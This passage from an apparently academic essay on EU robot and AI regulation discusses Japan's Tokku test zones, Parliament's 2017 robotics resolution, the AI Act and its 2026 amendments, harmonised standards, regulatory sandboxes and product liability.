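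Adjustable rules solve this problem but bring back the earlier one. If a car's manufacturer can update its traffic rules overnight, a care robot's manufacturer can probably loosen its privacy settings the same way. The law would then have to control who may change a built-in rule and require whoever changes it to tell the user.

### Testing robots where people will use them

Designers cannot tell from a drawing whether a confused person will find the override on a cooker. CORDIS contrasts industrial robots, which mostly work in orderly factories among trained staff, with service robots, which work in hospitals, homes and streets among untrained people. The safety of service robots depends largely on how the robot and the people around it affect each other. Palmerini adds in chapter 5.1 of the 2014 Parliament paper that a partly autonomous care robot may behave in unforeseen ways, and that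 an impaired user may be unable to control it.

Bertolini writes in chapter 1 that Europe needs a regulatory environment where robotic products can be "incubated, tested in real environments and eventually launched". Leenes and colleagues repeat the sentence almost word for word. Both texts give the example of ECHORD++, an EU-funded project whose aims included setting up specialised centres for testing robots in safe but realistic surroundings. This clearly supports testing outside the laboratory, but it does not amount to a call for zones where the ordinary law does not fully apply, because a test centre can operate under existing rules.

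Medical robots also need trials with patients, and Palmerini complains with good reason about applying procedures meant for medicines. The result of robotic surgery depends on the surgeon's practice, whereas a pill is the same whoever prescribes it. Surgeons also know when they are operating a robot, so researchers cannot hide the treatment from them as they can hide from a doctor which pill contains the drug. Engineers may also want to improve the software halfway through a trial.

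The 2017 article, which Palmerini co-wrote, describes the testing of medical devices as very poorly regulated, and counts it as progress that the draft EU regulation tried to align device trials with those for medicines. This seems to conflict with Palmerini's 2014 view, but the two are compatible if the alignment covers patient protections, such as informed consent and independent ethical review, and leaves researchers free to use other methods. Requiring the same methods as well would add to the problem she described in 2014.

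### Japan's Tokku zones

Trials in public places face a different obstacle, since the law may forbid the robot to be there. Stradella, in *La regolazione della Robotica e dell'Intelligenza artificiale* (2019), describes how Japan dealt with this through "Tokku" special zones. In 2002 the government passed a general law on such zones to try out economic and social reforms and revive less developed areas. The law covered fields as varied as schools, ports, farming and care homes. In 2003 Fukuoka Prefecture became the site of the first zone for developing and testing robots.

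A town or prefecture, alone or with others, started the process by drawing up a plan that set out the purpose of the zone, the exemptions it needed, and every project that would use them. The prime minister approved the plan if it met the standards in the general law and the heads of the government agencies responsible for the affected rules agreed. The agencies then checked periodically how the exemptions were working and whether the participants accepted and followed them. If the plan stopped meeting the standards, the prime minister could withdraw approval.

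Between 2004 and 2007, researchers from Waseda University tested two-legged humanoid robots at several places in the Fukuoka zone to see whether the robots could move through public spaces among ordinary people and objects. According to Stradella, these were the first trials of their kind in the world, and other parts of Japan later ran similar ones.

The main legal obstacle was road traffic law, which strictly limited what researchers could do on public streets. The zones gave universities and companies exemptions for their experiments. The law on traffic and urban spaces was also not suited to service robots or autonomous vehicles, and nobody was sure how safe the machines were or who would be liable for an accident. Researchers also used the zones to test robots that accompany a person through town. These robots have to deal with their user and the traffic at the same time, which is hard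 to reproduce in a laboratory.

A Tokku zone tests a rule together with a machine. If a walking robot crosses the road safely under an exemption, lawmakers learn something about the traffic law that they could not learn in a laboratory or by reading the statute.

### Stradella's proposal for Europe

Stradella proposes that willing EU countries try out special rules on robots and AI. They could use something like enhanced cooperation, which lets some member states go ahead without the others. Afterwards they would look at how the rules had affected technology and society and how many legal disputes they had caused. A European authority would draw up guidelines, monitor the experiments and identify the best practices, which the EU could then spread through soft law or harmonising legislation.

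She takes the idea partly from American federalism. In a 1932 Supreme Court case, Justice Louis Brandeis defended letting individual states experiment with their laws, and states have since adopted very different rules on autonomous vehicles. France has a more orderly model. Since a constitutional reform in 2003, its legislature has been able to pass temporary experimental laws. At the end of the trial, it decides whether to keep, change or drop the rules.

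The French model seems better for robots because it requires lawmakers to revisit the question. The American approach produces many varied experiments, but nobody has to compare the results. Stradella's European authority would fill that gap.

Her measure of success is less convincing where it relies on counting disputes. Leenes and colleagues observe that many European countries have had very little product liability litigation, but they do not think this proves European products are safer. A country with few lawsuits over robots may have good rules, or its courts may be slow and expensive. The authority would also need records of accidents and near misses, including those that no one took to a lawyer.

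### The limits of a testing zone

Unlike a patient in a clinical trial, who can refuse to take part, a pedestrian who meets a robot being tested in the street has usually not agreed to anything. A local authority's approval gives the trial some democratic backing, but it is not the same as each person's consent. Leenes and colleagues similarly note that operators of surveillance drones cannot use consent as their legal basis for processing data about the people below. A testing zone would need another legal basis, clear signs, and robots with built-in safeguards such as blurring.

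An exemption from traffic law also does not settle who pays if the robot knocks somebody over. If the zone relaxed liability too, injured passers-by would bear the cost of an experiment they never joined. The organisers could avoid this by taking out insurance that pays victims without proof of fault, much as Bertolini proposes for cars. Lawmakers could also use the premium as a rough first estimate of the risk.

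Small trials reveal common problems much better than rare ones. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips without an accident. If the true chance of an accident were 0.3% per trip, the robot would still have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). The trial therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate of nearly three accidents per 1,000 trips. At that rate, a city with 100 of these robots, each making ten trips a day, would average nearly three accidents a day.

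Public reactions may not transfer either. Leenes and colleagues report that people in Japan tend to welcome robots more than people in the West do, which some writers attribute to the Shinto belief that objects have spirits. That explanation is very broad, and opinions differ within each country. Still, if people in Fukuoka welcome a robot, that is only weak evidence that people in Pisa would. The local authority may also want the zone to succeed because it hopes for investment, which is a reason to have someone else judge the results.

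Some harms take longer to appear than any street trial lasts. CORDIS mentions the fear that care robots could leave older people isolated or dependent on machines. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people at home for years and compare them with others who had only human carers. Palmerini's moratorium would be hardest to apply to such harms, because the evidence needed to lift it could come only from letting some people live with the robots.

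## How far does later EU law on robots and AI follow these ideas?

RoboLaw clearly influenced the resolution on robots that the European Parliament adopted in February 2017. There is much less evidence that it influenced the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Some of the Act resembles what Palmerini and her colleagues wanted, and some of it does the opposite.

### The Parliament's 2017 resolution

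In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on robots. It did not cite RoboLaw. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee did not cite it either in the first version, *Draft Report with Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). In the explanatory statement to the committee's final version, *Report with Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), it credited "experts from very diverse backgrounds" without naming them.

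When Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, asked Mady Delvaux, the member who drafted the report, about RoboLaw, she replied that the project's outcome "laid the cornerstone" of Parliament's work. She had learned of the project at a workshop in autumn 2014. Her answer is good evidence that RoboLaw influenced Parliament, though she did not say which proposals Parliament took from it.

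One passage in Parliament's final resolution probably came from Bertolini. The 2016 draft made strict liability the rule, but the final resolution asked the Commission to weigh it against a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person able to minimise risks and deal with negative impacts, whether or not that person was negligent (paragraphs 53 to 55). *From RoboLaw Project to the New European Regulation*, an undated news item from Palmerini's university, the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies, describes Bertolini's proposal to the committee in almost the same words and refers to the committee's decision as still to come.

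The clearest sign of Palmerini's own influence is in the annex. She had recommended the Commission's 2008 nanotechnology code as a model for robotics. Parliament attached a voluntary code for robotics engineers, and some of its clauses follow the 2008 code nearly word for word, including one that holds people accountable for the effects of their work on "present and future generations". But Parliament's foresight unit helped to draft the annex and may have found the model without her. Parliament agreed with Palmerini that a code should complement legislation rather than replace it, but did not adopt her idea that a product following the code should count as fit for the market.

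The rest of the resolution resembles RoboLaw's work only in part. Like RoboLaw, Parliament discussed cars, care robots, medical robots and human repair and enhancement separately (paragraphs 24 to 40), but it added drones, which RoboLaw had left out. It wanted minimum professional requirements for surgeons who use robots, much like Bertolini's certificate. It also wanted a common definition of "smart autonomous robots", a register of advanced robots and possibly a European agency. RoboLaw's argument that robots have too little in common counts against at least the common definition.

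Parliament was closer to Bertolini than to Palmerini on technical standards. It wanted the Commission to harmonise them internationally so as to encourage innovation and protect consumers (paragraph 22). It did not ask whether private bodies had the legitimacy to write them.

Parliament called real-life trials essential and asked for uniform criteria for member states to use in choosing test areas (paragraph 23). Weng had asked Delvaux whether Europe could copy Japan's Tokku zones. Delvaux cited the same criteria and did not endorse relaxing the law inside such areas, although she wanted road traffic law changed so that companies could test automated cars. In the annex, Parliament told designers to get a research ethics committee's approval before testing a robot in a real environment.

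Parliament also listed insurance, compensation funds and limited liability, all of which appear in Bertolini's work, among the options for the Commission to study (paragraph 59). But it insisted that, except for property damage, victims should not receive less merely because a robot had harmed them (paragraph 52). A fund that blocked lawsuits and paid less than a court would award would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

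The best-known option was to give robots legal status as "electronic persons". Parliament's 2016 draft mentioned "specific rights and obligations" for them. The final resolution dropped the rights and put the idea off to "the long run". RoboLaw had also considered legal personhood for some robots, but Parliament could have found the idea in many other places. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), thought personhood solved a problem that did not exist, and considered the voluntary code the most important proposal.

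Parliament passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. EU Reporter explained that the Commission could decline to follow it but had to give reasons. The Commission never proposed a general directive on robots, and EU lawmakers have not given robots the legal status of electronic persons.

### One law for AI, with separate routes for products

The AI Act covers AI systems in every sector and sorts them by risk. Article 5 prohibits some practices. Systems that Article 6 classifies as high-risk must meet requirements including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity (Articles 8 to 15). The Act imposes few duties for most other systems.

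The AI Act departs from the case-by-case approach by applying the same list of requirements to a program that ranks job applicants and to the AI in a surgical robot. But it is not the law of robots that RoboLaw rejected, because it doesn't cover robots without AI. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, also sorts systems by what they do to people, as RoboLaw wanted.

There is little direct evidence of a link. The Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies' *EURA Summer School Brochure* (2022) lists Palmerini and Bertolini as teachers alongside Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. This shows that they had contact, but not whether it influenced Benifei.

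The EU has already amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission published the package containing it in November 2025, and the AI part took effect on 27 July 2026. The new Article 113 delays the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

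For robots, the more important change is in Annex I, which lists EU product laws in two sections. If a product falls under a law in Section A, its manufacturer must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly. For Section B, the requirements have to reach the manufacturer through the product law itself (Article 2(2)). The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The four kinds of robot that RoboLaw studied now follow different routes:

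| Machine | Main product law | How the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars | Vehicle approval rules (Section B) | Through later vehicle rules |
| Surgical robots | Medical Devices Regulation (Section A) | Directly, from August 2028 |
| Prostheses | Medical Devices Regulation (Section A) | Directly, but only if the device needs an outside check |
| Non-medical care robots | Machinery Regulation (Section B) | Through new machinery requirements, by August 2028 |

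Article 6(1) covers AI only if it is a product or safety component that needs third-party assessment. This condition could exclude many robotic hands, because manufacturers can often certify simpler medical devices themselves.

The machinery change seems to have come from the negotiations. The Machinery Regulation appears in the title of the final law but not in the title of the Commission's proposal, as quoted in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over Annex I delayed the deal beyond April.

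EU lawmakers justified the move by the "specific nature" of machinery and the need to avoid overlapping rules. This reasoning resembles RoboLaw's. Robots will come under a separate legal instrument, but its content will stay largely cross-sector, because the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act and give a consistent level of protection.

Medical devices stayed in Section A, although in December 2025 the Commission had proposed moving them too, in a separate reform. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can lift particular AI Act duties where a Section A law protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

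The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the old directive in January 2027, goes further in one respect than the standards RoboLaw criticised. Manufacturers must consider psychological stress from working with a machine as well as physical injury. They also need an independent assessment if a self-learning system performs a safety function.

Still, the AI Act's route for classifying products as high-risk depends on physical safety. The omnibus clarified that AI that serves only convenience or user assistance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1a) and (1b)). A care robot could therefore be high-risk because of its collision avoidance, but not because it records private conversations. Data protection law still applies to the recordings, but the Act departs from Palmerini, who wanted dignity and privacy to help decide how strictly the law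 treats a robot.

The AI Act also departs from Bertolini's proposal for a surgeons' certificate. Since July 2026, Article 4 has only required companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. For high-risk systems, Article 26 will require human overseers to be competent and trained. This is a stronger requirement, but less specific than a certificate.

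Later EU law more closely matches Palmerini's advice to rely on design first, with a ban as the fallback. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If that is not the system's purpose, the ban applies only where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. This rule puts design before prohibition, as Palmerini did, though there is no evidence that lawmakers took the idea from her.

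### Standards that came later than the law

Article 40 extends the presumption of conformity to high-risk AI systems that follow harmonised standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the necessary standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. In July 2026, EU lawmakers gave the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

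The legislature finished before the standards bodies, which weakens one of Palmerini's arguments for soft law, that experts can move faster than parliaments. The comparison is a little unfair, because the standards bodies had to start from almost nothing on subjects such as human oversight. They may still be quicker at amending a standard than the legislature is at amending a law.

The delay strengthens her worry about certainty. A manufacturer could read its duties in the Official Journal but could not tell exactly what would satisfy them. For some products, a missing standard also removes a cheaper option. Certain product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. If such a product contains high-risk AI, Article 43(3) allows this only if the manufacturer also applies standards or "common specifications" that cover all of the AI requirements. Common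 specifications are rules that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing (Article 41). Manufacturers can therefore find a standard hard to avoid in practice, even though it is legally voluntary.

Until there are AI standards specific to machinery, lawmakers let manufacturers use the standards written for the AI Act and receive the same presumption. This is sensible, but it works only if those general standards are ready in time.

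A court case bears on the legitimacy of standards and public access to them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in seeing them outweighed the commercial interests.

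The judgment gives Palmerini's concern about private rule-makers a firmer basis, since the Court accepted that documents written by private bodies form part of the law. It also partly addresses Fosch Villaronga and Golia's complaint about paying to read standards. But the case concerned a request for access to harmonised standards, and the judgment did not abolish copyright in standards or make every ISO document free.

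Being able to read a standard also does not give people a part in writing it. Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga found in *An iterative regulatory process for robot governance* that standards bodies welcome participants but do not actively invite user groups. The researchers surveyed robot developers and met a member of the ISO group revising the standard for personal care robots. The group had intended to take account of children, older people and pregnant women, but its 2020 revision changed nothing in this respect. The Court's judgment would help people discover such a gap but would not oblige anyone to fill it.

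Codes have a weaker legal effect than standards. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, can rely on codes of practice to show that they meet their obligations (Articles 53 and 56), but EU lawmakers state in the omnibus that these codes give no presumption of conformity. Codes of conduct under Article 95 are voluntary and mostly concern systems that are not high-risk. Under the AI Act, harmonised standards and common specifications have something like the effect Palmerini wanted for a code, but codes themselves do not.

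### Sandboxes and tests in the street

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox for AI, alone or with other states. The omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, so a country without a sandbox today is not breaking the law. Spain created the legal basis for its sandbox in November 2023.

In a sandbox, the company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority supervises development and testing for a limited time. The company remains liable for any harm. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids administrative fines under the AI Act (Article 57(12)). Unlike a Tokku zone, an AI sandbox mainly helps a company comply with rules that stay in place.

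Robots also have less access to sandboxes than software does. Under Article 2(2), the sandbox provisions apply to Section B products only once the product law contains the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The maker of a non-medical care robot may therefore have to wait for the new machinery requirements before using a sandbox.

The new Article 60a offers another way to test such robots. It lets member states, individually or together, set up frameworks for testing Section B products in real conditions. The company and the authority must agree on a plan, and the authorities must remove practical obstacles, including problems with access to public infrastructure. This is closer to what RoboLaw and Delvaux called for than an ordinary sandbox is. But participation is optional, so Europe could end up with very different schemes. Member states must notify the Commission of their frameworks, but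 Article 60a does not require anyone to compare the results, which Stradella's European authority would have done.

The safeguards include informed consent from people who take part, protection for vulnerable participants, and a six-month limit that the company can extend once. These work well for a resident who tries a care robot at home. It is less clear how they apply to a pedestrian who passes a delivery robot, because the Act defines a test subject as someone who participates. If the robot hurts the pedestrian, the company is still liable under the ordinary rules.

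### Liability moved the other way

EU lawmakers did not adopt Bertolini's no-fault funds or his exemptions for producers. The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 keeps one strict liability regime for all products and explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also removes the threshold for small property claims, so someone whose robotic hand dropped a glass could now sue for the glass. Bertolini saw standards as a reason to reduce liability, but under the directive, meeting a technical standard does not by itself protect the producer.

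The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove that somebody's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Fault-based claims, such as one against a hospital that used a robot carelessly, therefore still depend mostly on national law. Palmerini wanted binding European rules on liability. The EU has such rules for producers, but far fewer for the people and organisations that use robots.

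### Why have a cross-sector law at all?

EU lawmakers argue in the omnibus that AI brings some risks of its own, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attacks. These risks can appear in both cars and medical devices. A single law for all sectors means that each sector does not have to develop its own rules for them, and it also covers uses that no product law regulates, such as software that ranks job applicants.

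General-purpose models are the hardest case for RoboLaw. Suppose a company puts the same model in a companion robot, a tutoring app and a hospital assistant, and it gives dangerous advice in all three. If each product had its own regulator, that regulator could demand a repair to the product, but the fault lies in the model, which may belong to another company. RoboLaw's method begins with what a machine is for, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses in advance. Prostheses raised a smaller version of this problem, but the compensation fund proposed for them would pay people after an accident, not correct a fault that thousands of products share.

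The AI Act requires the model's developer to provide technical documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models (Article 53), and, if the model has systemic risk, to assess and reduce that risk (Article 55). The Commission enforces these duties. Under the new Article 75, its AI Office also supervises many AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, but not AI related to products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. National authorities therefore remain responsible for the companion robot if one of those laws covers it, while the Commission supervises the model inside it. The two will have to cooperate if the robot gives harmful advice.

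Sector rules also have problems. Drukarch and colleagues cite a warning from an official study of the old Machinery Directive that developers facing several overlapping laws might apply the wrong one. But a common list of requirements cannot settle how much a care robot should record or how a surgeon should train, and RoboLaw's method still seems better for those questions.

Palmerini's 2014 position is compatible with both, since a law on general-purpose models could address one of her "clusters of themes". The 2017 article, which she co-wrote, kept this mixed approach but called more strongly for legislation that lawmakers can revise easily. It appeared four years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it does not show whether she would approve of the Act.
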